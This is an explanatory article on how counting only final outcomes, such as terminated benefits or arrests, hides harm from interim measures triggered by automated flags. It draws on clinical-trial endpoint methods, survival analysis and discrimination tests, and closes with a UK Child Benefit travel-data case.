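# How the endpoint chosen for incident reporting can hide harms from AI-flagged interventions

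## What happens between an AI flag and a final decision

Public agencies, police forces and online platforms use software to flag people, payments and posts that may break a rule. A person then decides how to respond, and the organisation later publishes figures on the results. Those figures usually cover final outcomes, such as arrests, terminated benefits or banned accounts. They can omit people whom the organisation restricted for a while and then cleared.

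In an invented example, a benefits agency runs a model every month that compares its 40,000 housing-benefit claimants with payroll records. On 3 March the model links one claimant to a wage she never declared. A caseworker reviews the match on 5 March and finds it plausible. The next day the agency suspends her payments and writes to ask her for payslips and bank statements. She borrows money for the rent and sends the documents. On 24 April a second caseworker finds that the wage belongs to another woman with the same name, and the agency resumes the payments and pays the arrears.

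At the end of the year, the agency publishes the number of benefits it terminated after a match and the money it recovered. Neither figure includes the claimant, so anyone who used terminations to measure the model's effect on people would miss what happened to her. Publishing the number of decisions in claimants' favour would help a little, but it would count her only as one clearance and wouldn't show that she went seven weeks without rent money.

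### From score to outcome

Most systems of this kind follow roughly the same chain.

1. Scoring. Software compares a record, a face, a sound or a message with a model or a list and produces a score or a match. Everyone in the data goes through this, mostly without knowing it.
2. Flagging. When the score passes a limit that someone has set, the system sends an alert or puts the case in a queue.
3. Human review. An employee looks at the flag and drops it or takes it further. The look may last seconds or days.
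4. Contact. Someone writes to the person, phones, knocks on the door or stops them in the street.
5. Interim measure. The organisation holds back money, locks an account or keeps the person where they are while it finds out more.
6. Decision. The organisation closes the case, for or against the person.
7. Appeal or reversal. The person contests the decision or the organisation corrects it, sometimes after the original has gone into the year's figures.

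Steps 3 to 5 often happen in a different order, since an officer who receives an alert may stop someone before checking the match. A case can also end at any point after the flag. A yearly total of adverse decisions includes only the cases that reached step 6 and were decided against the person.

As long as a human takes the action that follows a flag, the reporting problem is the same whether the flag came from machine learning, in which software derives its scoring rule from past cases, or from a simple comparison of names and dates. The source of the flag also makes little difference to the claimant.

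| Term | Meaning | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | An automated output (score, match or alert) that singles out a person, case or item for human attention or action | The match of 3 March |
| Intervention | Anything done to someone because of a flag, from a request for documents to an arrest | The letter and the suspension |
| Interim measure | A restriction imposed before the final decision | The suspension |
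| Terminal outcome | The last formal decision in a case | The decision of 24 April to leave the benefit in place |
| Cleared case | A flagged case in which the final decision finds nothing against the person or item | Hers |
| Endpoint | The event an organisation has chosen to count when it reports results or harms | Benefits terminated |
| Denominator | The total by which a count is divided to give a rate | All 40,000 claimants, or only those with a flag |
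| Time under restriction | How long an interim measure lasted, including cases that are still open | 49 days |
| Reporting threshold | The severity at which a rule requires an event to be reported as an incident | For example, wrongful loss of the benefit |

Which decision counts as final depends on who is reporting. A police force may treat an arrest as the final decision, even if the case then goes to court.

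Two more terms, incident and near miss, come from safety reporting. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property. A near miss is an event that could have led to an incident, and the paper classes it separately, as a hazard. Some safety-critical industries collect reports of near misses as well as incidents, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses.

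An agency that thinks of harm as wrongful termination will treat the claimant's case as a near miss, because a caseworker caught the mistake in time. The OECD wording suggests it was an actual incident, because the suspension itself cost her money and "indirectly" seems to cover harms that pass through a human decision. Her loss may be too small to matter much alone, but Perset and Aranda add that an accumulation of smaller incidents could lead to a serious one. Nobody can detect that accumulation without counting the small incidents.

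### Where the word "endpoint" comes from

"Endpoint" is a term from clinical trials. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from a joint working group of the US Food and Drug Administration and National Institutes of Health, defines it as "a precisely defined variable intended to reflect an outcome of interest". An outcome is a change in the patient, and the endpoint is what the researchers decided to measure about it, including when and with which instrument. The claimant's suspension was an outcome in this sense, but the agency had no endpoint for it.

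In a clinical trial, the primary endpoint determines whether the trial met its objective, and secondary endpoints support it or show further effects. A surrogate endpoint replaces a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. For example, blood pressure can stand in for strokes. Regulators want strong evidence that a change in a surrogate predicts the benefit patients care about before they treat it as validated. An agency that uses wrongful terminations as its only measure of harm is also relying on a surrogate. By the medical standard, it would need data showing that terminations rise and fall with suspensions and delays.

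A composite endpoint combines several events, such as heart attack, stroke and death, into one. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guidance document for drug companies, warns that a composite can improve while its most serious component gets worse. Analysts also usually count only each patient's first event. In RENAAL, a kidney disease trial, the composite covered a doubling of serum creatinine (a blood marker of failing kidneys), end-stage kidney disease and death. Doublings made up 52% of first events and deaths 29%, but that breakdown left out deaths that followed a doubling. A single published total of "interventions" would have both problems. A letter would count as much as an arrest, and a person who got a letter and was later arrested might be counted only for the letter. The FDA's remedy is to report each component separately.

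The guidance also covers serious but rare events. If a trial would have too few deaths to reveal an effect, researchers often choose a more frequent or earlier event as the primary endpoint and keep death as a secondary one. Organisations that report only wrongful arrests or terminations do roughly the opposite, counting the severe, infrequent event and leaving out the common one that comes before it.

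Medicine also reports harm separately from efficacy, and this is the practice most worth borrowing. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. The checklist includes all harms or unintended events in each group of patients, and how the researchers defined and looked for them. The guideline strongly discourages using thresholds to choose which harms to report. An earlier comparison of journal articles with the US National Cancer Institute's own trial database found that the articles under-reported low-grade events.

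Two distinctions from clinical trial reporting also apply to AI flags. CONSORT separates harms that researchers looked for systematically from harms that patients happened to mention, and warns that the second kind of data is prone to gaps. An organisation that learns of harm only through complaints has this weaker kind of data. Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials*, explain that an adverse event is any untoward medical occurrence in a participant, whereas an adverse reaction presumes that the treatment caused it. For AI flags, this means recording the suspension before arguing about whether the model, the caseworker or the payroll data was to blame. If attribution comes first, the organisation can leave the suspension unrecorded on the grounds that a human made the decision.

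CONSORT also recommends a flow diagram showing how many participants entered the trial, received the treatment, dropped out and reached the analysis, with reasons for the losses. The seven-step chain could go into such a diagram almost unchanged.

The analogy with clinical trials fails in several ways. Unlike trial participants, who agree to take part and are followed up at set times, people with a flag against them have agreed to nothing and may never learn of it. An agency that acts on every flag also lacks the comparison group that lets researchers in a randomised trial estimate how many of the harms would have happened anyway. And while the patient who bears a treatment's side effects is usually the one who might get better, the claimant got nothing out of her seven weeks, and any benefit from the matching programme went to public funds.

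The main event can also measure either benefit or harm. CONSORT notes that a heart attack can be a measure of harm in a trial of painkillers and of benefit in a trial of aspirin. An arrest can be both within a single programme, because it is a success if the police have the right person and a serious harm if they do not. The number of arrests alone therefore does not show how many were successes and how many were harms.

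One argument for using few endpoints in medical trials is that each extra endpoint gives a useless drug another chance to look effective. At the usual significance level, the probability of a false favourable result is 2.5% with one test and about 22% with ten independent tests. This argument does not apply to an organisation that only counts suspensions, because it is not claiming success. It could still mislead, however, by counting many things and publishing only the most favourable count.

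### Harm before the decision

Research on public administration offers one reason to treat a step on the way to a decision as a harm in its own right. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the burdens of dealing with the state into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what a programme is and what it requires. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and demands. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and loss of control over one's own affairs.

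The claimant bore all three. She had to find out why the money had stopped and which office could restart it, then collect payslips and statements, all while the agency treated her as a possible cheat. Moynihan and colleagues observe that welfare procedures can require the kind of evidence that citizens otherwise give only when suspected of breaking the law. They add that uncertainty about vital income may increase stress, though researchers had done little to measure the effect.

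Their evidence is strongest for compliance costs. In a survey of people who were probably eligible for US food stamps but did not receive them, 40% pointed to the paperwork and 37% to the difficulty of finding time to apply. Among those who began an application and gave up, a quarter blamed the burdens of the process. Evidence on psychological costs is thinner, and one field experiment that tried to reduce the stigma of a tax credit did not raise take-up. These studies concern people applying for help, so extending their findings to people who have been flagged is an inference. If it holds, some eligible claimants will stop answering letters and lose the benefit, and the agency will count them among its terminations.

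In a later book, Herd and Moynihan argue that burdens are often hardest on disadvantaged people, because they have the least money and energy to deal with them. For example, a claimant with savings might have found the seven weeks only irritating.

The other answer comes from the criminal courts. In *The Process is the Punishment*, a 1979 study of the lower court in New Haven, Connecticut, Feeley argued that the real burden on people facing minor charges came before the judge did anything. They lost wages, paid commissions to bail bondsmen and fees to lawyers, and wasted days. *Process Is the Punishment* (Feeley 1998), a shorter statement of the argument, points out that observers who look at the sentences tend to find such courts lenient. Using the sentence as the endpoint hides the harm done before it.

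No case in Feeley's sample went to trial. Wiles (1979), in *Malcolm M. Feeley, The Process Is The Punishment*, a review of the book, explains that taking an early way out was less burdensome than a trial for the great majority of defendants, including those whom a court would eventually have acquitted. Some pleaded guilty to get out of jail. Feeley (2018), in *How to Think About Criminal Court Reform*, recalls that 102 people in the study stayed in detention until their cases ended and pleaded guilty, and that only a handful received substantial jail sentences. Detention, the interim measure, helped to produce the terminal outcome. A guilty plea obtained this way is poor evidence that the arrest was right, yet it goes into the statistics as a conviction.

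Geller (2016) later found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *The Process Is Still the Punishment*, which followed more than 100,000 New York City arrests from the first police contact to the end of the case. Most people arrested for low-level offences escaped severe formal penalties but carried considerable burdens before their cases ended, and these burdens varied from court to court. Some consequences also outlast the case. Jain (2025) writes in *Arrest Unbound* that an arrest record can lead to deportation, the loss of a professional licence or the disruption of child custody.

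None of this research involved AI flags. Wiles pointed out that Feeley's account contains little evidence of how defendants themselves saw the process. Their behaviour fits a model of cost-cutting, but that does not prove they reasoned that way. Feeley also doubted that defendants as a group would do better in a more formal court, because formality takes time and money. Likewise, a second review of every flag could protect the claimant from a wrong termination but also keep her payments frozen for longer.

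### When a check is a fair price

Any system of checks bothers some people who have done nothing wrong, such as passengers who have paid their fare or taxpayers who filed honest returns. Moynihan and colleagues write that burdens often serve legitimate purposes and are "not inherently bad". Separating eligible from ineligible claimants for a means-tested benefit takes questions and documents. On this view, the system worked as it should when the claimant was cleared, because the model flagged a possible problem and a person resolved it.

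Many interventions are slight. A caseworker may settle a flag in two minutes without contacting anyone, and a person may answer a letter with one phone call. Counting each of these as a harm would make the serious cases harder to find among the trivial ones and give staff a reason to stop recording. The length of a case alone is also a crude measure of harm. Feeley found that delay helped the accused as often as it hurt them, so a long case matters most when the person spends it under a restriction.

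These are good arguments against treating every flag as an injury, but much weaker ones for leaving interim measures out of the count. The official who designs a check is badly placed to judge how much of a burden it is, and Moynihan and colleagues warn that burdens that seem minor to an administrator can have dramatic effects on the people who face them. Seven weeks without housing benefit may look like routine verification to an official but lead to an eviction notice for the recipient. To tell that case from the two-minute check, an auditor needs to know how long the restriction lasted and what it stopped the person from doing, which a total of terminated benefits doesn't show.

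## How counting only final outcomes distorts the figures

A hypothetical example illustrates how much a count of final outcomes can leave out. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to score 100,000 claims in a year. The model flags 2,000 of them, and the agency puts each flagged claim on hold while a caseworker checks it. Caseworkers clear 1,700 claims after a mean of 12 days, and all of those claimants were entitled to the money. They deny the other 300, 270 correctly and 30 wrongly. The 30 people wrongly denied go without payment for a mean of 90 days from the start of the hold, until they win an appeal.

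| Result of the flag (invented cohort) | People | Mean days without payment | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 1,700 | 12 | 20,400 |
| Wrongly denied | 30 | 90 | 2,700 |
| Both | 1,730 | 13.4 | 23,100 |

### Holds that end in clearance

An agency that counts only wrongful denials will report that 30 entitled people spent a total of 2,700 days without their money. Counting the cleared holds adds 1,700 people and 20,400 days. The agency's figures therefore leave out more than 98% of the people affected and about 88% of the days.

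One wait of 90 days may still do more harm than eight waits of 11 days. One way to allow for this is to score harm as the square of the wait in days, so that doubling the wait quadruples the score. If everyone waited exactly the mean for their row of the table, the cleared holds would then score 244,800 and the wrongful denials 243,000. Even with this much extra weight on long waits, the agency's endpoint would cover only about half the harm. On a steeper scale, wrongful denials would account for most of the harm, but the agency would have to count the cleared holds before anyone could apply either scale to them.

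The choice of endpoint also affects how managers run the programme. If a manager adds a second review that halves the number of wrongful denials but makes every hold five days longer, the published figure falls from 30 to 15 and the review looks like a clear success, even though it adds far more days than it saves. It saves at most 1,350 days for the 15 people it protects and adds 8,500 days of holds for the 1,700 cleared claimants.

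### Dividing by everyone scored

The 30 wrongful denials are 0.03% of the claims scored, 1.5% of the flags and 10% of the denials. All three rates are correct. A claimant who has never heard from the agency may care about the 0.03%, someone whose payment has just stopped needs the 1.5%, and a judge hearing an appeal would want the 10%.

The agency could also easily lower the rate per claim scored without helping anyone. If it scored every claim once a month and counted scores instead of claims, the denominator would be 1.2 million and the rate would be 0.0025%, for the same 30 people. London's Metropolitan Police can similarly divide false facial recognition alerts by faces scanned or by total alerts.

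Researchers who study the police have to decide which encounters belong in the denominator. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, count only encounters that could have led to a stop. This excludes most contacts between officers and the public, such as passing on the pavement. Including them would add many zeros and automatically make any effect look smaller.

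The rate per claim scored shows how much of the population a programme reaches, and it is essential for comparing groups, as a later example shows. But it should be reported alongside the rate per flag, and both rates change a lot once the numerator includes cleared holds. With those holds included, the agency withheld money from an entitled person in 1.7% of the claims it scored and 86.5% of the claims it flagged.

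### Treating the decision as proof

The agency will probably judge the model by how many of its flags were right. The easiest way to estimate this is to count denials, which gives 300 out of 2,000, or 15%. The true figure is 270, or 13.5%. The gap is small because the caseworkers in this invented example are good at their job. If they tended to defer to the model, they would wrongly deny more people, and the model would appear more accurate.

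The agency learns of a wrongful denial only when someone contests it. In the cohort, all 30 people appealed and won. If only ten had done so, the agency would have recorded 3.3% of denials as errors instead of 10%, despite having made the same mistakes. A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that the decisions were good. If the developer trains the next version of the model on past decisions, wrongful denials that were never reversed will also enter the training data as examples of ineligible claims.

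The solution is to establish the truth from evidence independent of the decision. Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, stress the need for such data when testing for discrimination in US disability insurance awards. The invented agency could give a random 100 of the 300 denials to a different caseworker who sees neither the score nor the first decision. On average, that caseworker would find ten errors, whether or not anyone had appealed.

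A sample of the cleared claims would also be useful. In the invented cohort, all 1,700 are assumed to be entitled, but a real agency can't assume this because some ineligible people will talk their way through the check. Counting their waits as harm to entitled people would overstate the total.

### Reversals that overwrite the original decision

Many of these errors can also disappear from the database. Suppose the agency's system has one status field for each claim. The field changes from "in payment" to "on hold" when the model flags the claim, then to "denied", and back to "in payment" when the claimant wins an appeal. Each new status overwrites the previous one.

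If an analyst counts the statuses after all the appeals are over, she will find 270 denials, all of them correct, because the 30 wrongful ones have been reversed and those claims are back to "in payment". If she counts before any appeal has succeeded, she will find 300 denials and no reversals. Either way, she will report zero wrongful denials. Both counts also miss the 1,700 cleared holds, because those claims have gone back to "in payment" too.

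The remedy is to add a new row for every change instead of overwriting the existing one. A wrongly denied claim would then have separate dated rows for the flag, the hold, the denial, the reversal and the payment. The agency could also calculate the 90 days from those dates.

A reversal can fall in a later year than the denial it corrects. If the model flags a claim in November and the claimant wins in March, a report on the calendar year will include the denial and leave out the correction. It is cleaner to follow all the flags raised in one year until their cases end, and to reissue the figures as appeals are decided. But the published figures will then keep changing, which officials may find awkward to explain.

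### Cases that are still open

The cohort described so far includes only cases that have ended. In practice, some holds will still be in place when the agency writes its report, and these are likely to include the longest ones.

In a hypothetical group of ten holds that began on the same day, six ended after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 days, and four were still in place at day 30. Counting only the six closed cases gives a mean of 4.5 days (27 ÷ 6). Including the four open cases, which have already lasted 30 days each, raises the mean to at least 14.7 days (147 ÷ 10), and that minimum will rise until the last hold ends.

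Reporting only closed cases gives an agency an incentive to leave old ones open. If it closed the four old holds on day 40, its published mean would rise from 4.5 to 18.7 days in the same month it cleared the backlog.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a study ends before all the patients have died or relapsed. They call the unfinished cases censored and use survival curves to include them. Despite the name, the event doesn't have to be death. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* describes survival data as the time from a well-defined date to any given endpoint. For a benefits agency, the date would be the start of the hold and the endpoint would be the return of the money.

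The standard method is Kaplan–Meier. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, explains that it multiplies together the chances of getting through each interval. If *n* cases are still going just before a given day and *d* of them end on that day, the share remaining is the previous share multiplied by (1 − *d*/*n*). For the ten holds above, the curve falls by ten percentage points on each day from day 2 to day 7, then stays at 40% until day 30.

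That result needs no special method, since four out of ten is 40%. Kaplan–Meier becomes useful when holds begin on different dates. Suppose one of the four open holds has only just completed its fourth day. Leaving it out would discard those four days of data, and treating it as a 30-day hold would mean guessing that it will last that long. Kaplan–Meier counts it among the ongoing cases through day 4 and drops it after that.

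| Day | Holds in place just before | Holds that end | Share still on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 35% |

The estimate for day 30 is now 35%. An agency could publish the share of cases still on hold after, say, 7, 30 and 90 days, so readers would see the long waits that a mean of closed cases leaves out. It could also give the median, which is 6 days in this example, but it can't give a true mean until the last case closes.

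The method assumes that the unfinished cases will end much like the others, which would be wrong if the agency had changed its model in December and the newer holds were harder to resolve. It also assumes that cases end independently of one another. If a manager releases 500 holds on one afternoon, the curve will still describe what happened, but the usual margins of error around it will be too narrow.

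The agency must also decide when to count a hold as over. If it counts a hold as ending at denial, the 30 wrongly denied claimants will appear to have had short holds, even though most of their 90-day wait came after the denial. Their holds should be measured until they receive the money.

### Two groups with the same denial rate

All of these distortions can affect one group more than another. Suppose the 100,000 claims in the cohort come from two groups of equal size.

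| Invented cohort by group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged and put on hold | 500 | 1,500 |
| Denied | 75 | 225 |
| Cleared | 425 | 1,275 |
| Denials per flag | 15% | 15% |
| Held and then cleared, per claim scored | 0.85% | 2.55% |

Members of B are three times as likely as members of A to have their money held and then be cleared. At 12 days each, these holds add up to 15,300 days for B and 5,100 for A. But if the agency publishes denials per flag, the rate will be 15% for both groups, and a reader may take that as a sign of fairness.

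This does not prove the model is unfair. Ineligible claims may be three times as common in B, perhaps because more of its members have irregular hours, so their declared income goes out of date sooner. A model that applied one standard to everybody would then flag B more often. But an eligible member of B would still face three times the risk of losing two weeks' money through no fault of her own. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has compared groups for one of its fraud models, and its results raise the same question.

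Prosecutors can charge two groups at equal rates while the burden falls unequally. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, studied felony arrests in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 46% of 1,637 alleged drug possession cases, and the rate was nearly the same for Black and white people. But 62% of those charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents. The prosecutors may have treated every case alike, and the burden was uneven because Black people were already overrepresented in the cases that reached them.

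### Records that begin at the stop

Equal rates per flag can also hide unequal treatment by the people who make the later decision. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) showed how this happens with police data in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*. The records begin at the stop, so they leave out people whom officers watched but didn't stop. Suppose officers stop white people only for serious offences such as assault but stop minority civilians for almost anything. The white people in the records will then be more dangerous on average, and officers may use force on a larger share of them. A researcher who compares force per stop could find no bias against minorities, or even a bias against white people.

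The same thing could be happening in the invented agency. Suppose 500 of group B's 1,500 flags rest on strong evidence that would lead to a flag in either group, and the other 1,000 rest on weak evidence that would not lead to a flag in group A. Caseworkers deny 125 of B's strong cases (25%) and 100 of its weak ones (10%), a total of 225. In group A, where all 500 flags rest on strong evidence, they deny 75 (15%). The denial rate per flag is 15% in both groups, even though caseworkers deny group B more often when the evidence is equally strong.

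Knox and colleagues derive a correction for the group that officers stop too readily. Applied to the agency, it needs three quantities:

- Δ, the difference between the groups in denials per flag, which is 0;
- ρ, the share of B's flags that the model would not have raised in group A, which is two-thirds;
- *r*, the rate of denials per flag in group A, which is 15%.

The effect per flag is Δ + ρ*r*, or 10%, which makes 150 denials over 1,500 flags. A direct count gives the same number, since the agency would have denied 75 of B's claims instead of 225 if it had treated B as it treats A. Most of these 150 people were probably ineligible, because the whole cohort has only 30 wrongful denials. But an ineligible member of A with the same record would have kept the money.

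Knox and colleagues applied the correction to about 5 million pedestrian stops by the New York Police Department between 2003 and 2013. They couldn't observe ρ, so they took it from earlier research, which implied that about a third of the stops of Black civilians would not have happened if the person had been white. Officers had used force on Black and Hispanic civilians about 780,000 times. The usual comparison suggests that 10% of these cases would not have occurred if the person had been white, and the correction raises that estimate to 39%. For handcuffing, it raises the estimated number of discriminatory cases from about 10,000 to 56,000.

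The result depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the records. It holds only if officers report every use of force and never stop a white person in a situation where they would have let a minority civilian go. It also requires that officers encounter the two groups in comparable circumstances, given the recorded details. Some of the estimates also require that force is at least as likely in encounters serious enough that officers would stop anyone as in discretionary ones.

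In a note called *bias both ways*, the political scientist Macartan Humphreys drops the assumption about serious encounters. In his example, some officers make few stops but are very violent towards the minority civilians they stop. The usual comparison then slightly overstates the bias, giving an effect of 28 percentage points when the true average over all recorded stops is 26. The formula with ρ, which covers only the minority civilians in the records, doesn't use the assumption Humphreys drops.

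Leavitt and colleagues relax the assumption about comparable circumstances and add the missing encounters to New York data from the same years. In their smallest example, officers stop one minority civilian and one white civilian and use force on both, so the difference is zero. If, in half of all relevant encounters, officers would stop the civilian only if that person were a minority, the records must be missing two white people whom officers did not stop. The rate of force against white civilians then falls from one in one to one in three, and the difference rises from zero to two-thirds.

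Assuming plausible numbers of missing encounters, the estimated racial disparity in the use of force in New York is substantial. The cause is less certain. Officers who use force more readily might also patrol the blocks where more minority civilians live, and modest differences of this kind could produce the disparity even if each officer treated everyone the same way in the same situation. Census data suggest that most patrol areas are racially mixed enough for this to be possible. An auditor of AI flags may similarly have good evidence that one group bears more of the burden but much weaker evidence of why.

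### The reply from Gaebler and colleagues

Gaebler and colleagues think the problem is more manageable when different people make the two decisions, as when an officer decides whether to arrest and a prosecutor then reads the file and decides whether to charge. Even if the arrests were discriminatory, a researcher who has everything the prosecutor saw can compare arrested people with equivalent files and see whether the prosecutor treats them differently by race. This requires a condition called subset ignorability, which means that among arrested people with the same recorded details, the race the prosecutor perceives is unrelated to how the prosecutor would have decided if the file had given either race.

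They tested this on simulated data with a known amount of discrimination. When the analysis included the officer's report, the estimates were right on average, however biased the arrests were. Without the report, the estimates were too low, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 30% of the time.

In the invented agency, the model has the officer's role and the caseworker has the prosecutor's. An auditor who could see the strength of the evidence behind each flag would compare the strong cases and find denial rates of 25% and 15%. That comparison would reveal the caseworkers' harshness, which accounts for 50 of the 150 extra denials, but it would miss the other 100 because they come from weak flags that have no counterpart in group A. Gaebler and colleagues advise restricting the comparison to cases that have counterparts, and warn that the answer then applies only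 to those cases.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that when officers discriminate in their stops and something unrecorded, such as suspicion, affects both the stop and the use of force, subset ignorability holds only if separate biases cancel out exactly. If officers stop everyone for assault but only minority civilians for jaywalking, stops of minority and other civilians are comparable only if officers use force as often on jaywalkers as on people committing assault. Subset ignorability could also hold if nothing unrecorded influenced both decisions, but they find that implausible when the same officer makes both within minutes.

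The two sides disagree less on this than the tone of their exchange suggests, since Gaebler and colleagues also say that the use of force by a single officer is hard to study. In another reply to the original article, *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) propose a different measure and also find that ignoring the selection can lead to severe underestimates of the risk of force for minorities.

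A benefits agency's situation is closer to the prosecutor's than to the officer's, because software makes the first decision from inputs the agency can store, and the caseworker works from a file. This helps an auditor only if the file is complete. If caseworkers rely on a phone call that nobody writes up, the auditor is missing the same kind of information as a researcher who has no arrest reports.

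To fill the gap in police records, Knox and colleagues recommend counting all encounters, for example by using highway cameras to record passing cars and then checking which ones the police stopped. An agency that scores every claim already has the equivalent data, as long as it keeps the scores of the claims it didn't flag. It can then multiply each group's flag rate by its rate of denials per flag to get the rate of denials per claim scored. That rate is 0.15% for A (1% times 15%) and 0.45% for B (3% times 15%), a threefold difference that the rate per flag doesn't show.

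Even this starts the count at a somewhat arbitrary point. Gaebler and colleagues note that something always happens before the first record, such as the decision to patrol one neighbourhood rather than another. For a benefits agency, it might be the decision to score only one type of benefit.

### What hit rates can and cannot show

Denials per flag is a hit rate, the share of searches or checks that find what they are meant to find. Researchers often use hit rates to test for discrimination, following an idea of the economist Gary Becker. If officers search one group on weaker evidence, their searches of that group should find contraband less often. The invented agency passes this test because 15% of flags lead to denials in both groups.

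A hit rate is an average over all searches, but a double standard shows up in the weakest case that someone still decides to search. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which officers search any driver who is at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband. They find it on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers. Comparing these hit rates would suggest discrimination against Black drivers, although the officers used the same 10% threshold for everyone. The rates differ because the white drivers they searched were, on average, more likely to be carrying contraband.

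Equal hit rates can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the model flags claims in group A only if they have at least a 15% chance of ending in denial, and all 500 it flags have exactly that chance. In group B, it flags claims with at least a 5% chance. It picks up 500 claims with a 35% chance of denial and 1,000 with a 5% chance, which gives 175 plus 50, or 225 denials. The published figures are the same as in the table above, but 1,000 members of B are on hold with evidence that would not have led the model to flag a member of A. The same figures would also result if all 2,000 flagged claims had a 15% chance of denial and B just had more of them, so nobody could distinguish these situations using only the totals.

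Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a starker case. They construct two sets of drivers with identical search rates and hit rates, so the usual tests point to discrimination against the same group in both. But in one set, that group has the higher search threshold. They propose estimating the thresholds directly with a statistical model. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, object that the results are sensitive to the exact form of the model.

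Gaebler and Goel suggest using the hit rate alongside the search rate. Their test indicates discrimination only if officers search a group more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. If only one of these is true, the test is inconclusive. They prove that a positive result is correct as long as the share of people who belong to a given group rises or falls steadily with risk. Data from lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions fit this condition only roughly, but in simulations the test still almost always identified the direction of discrimination correctly.

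In 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022, the combined test indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. The hit rate alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which conflicts with most other research.

For the invented agency, the combined test is inconclusive because B has more flags but the same hit rate. The test also gives only a yes or no answer, so it doesn't measure the size of a double standard. Like any test based on hit rates, it needs accurate outcomes, but here a denial counts as a hit even when the caseworker was wrong. If all 30 wrongful denials were in group B, only 195 of its 1,500 flags were right, or 13%, against 15% in group A, and the combined test would indicate discrimination against B. With only 500 flags in group A,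 a gap of two percentage points could easily be chance, so the agency would need several years of checked decisions to rely on that result.

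## Child benefit payments suspended on travel data in the United Kingdom

Between August and October 2025, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit payments to 23,794 people because airline records suggested they had left the country. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% of them were entitled to the money. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, investigated, and its report *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives enough detail to trace most of these people from flag to outcome.

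The flag came from automated data matching, in which software compared claimants' details with passenger records. The software did not use a model trained on past cases. HMRC told the auditors that it did not automate decisions to open an enquiry, suspend a payment or end a claim, and that staff made them by following guidance. But under this process, opening an enquiry almost always meant suspending the payment immediately.

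### From a flight record to a stopped payment

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. In 2026–27 it pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying for years after the family emigrates. HMRC estimated that it lost £270 million to all fraud and error in the benefit in 2024–25, or 2% of spending. People who move abroad without telling HMRC are one of the main causes.

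The process in 2025 had seven steps.

1. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the border, matched claimants against airline passenger records. It sent HMRC the details of those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.
2. HMRC removed some cases, such as claimants who had died and government staff posted overseas.
3. It opened an enquiry on the others and suspended their payments.
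4. It wrote to tell them so, and gave them a month to prove they lived in the UK with return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from their doctor.
5. Staff read the evidence and restored the payments, asked for more or ended the claim.
6. If no reply came within the month, HMRC ended the claim.
7. A claimant who disagreed could request a mandatory reconsideration, an internal review that comes before a formal appeal.

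The Home Office had warned HMRC that travel data could not by itself establish where someone lived. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so the records include people who cancelled or missed their flight. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, a news report, mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The match also used only flights, so anyone who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned. The same was true of people from Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border. Some claimants were also matched to another person's travel records.

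### A pilot judged by its ineligible claims

HMRC tested the idea between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 of them with basic checks and another 527 because Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll records showed that the claimant still had a job in the UK. It then opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended payments in every case, and found 2,245 claimants ineligible.

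That is 61%, higher than the rate of about 50% for HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments and that the full scheme would return £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 the Treasury usually expects. A cross-government board that oversees data sharing recommended a wider rollout.

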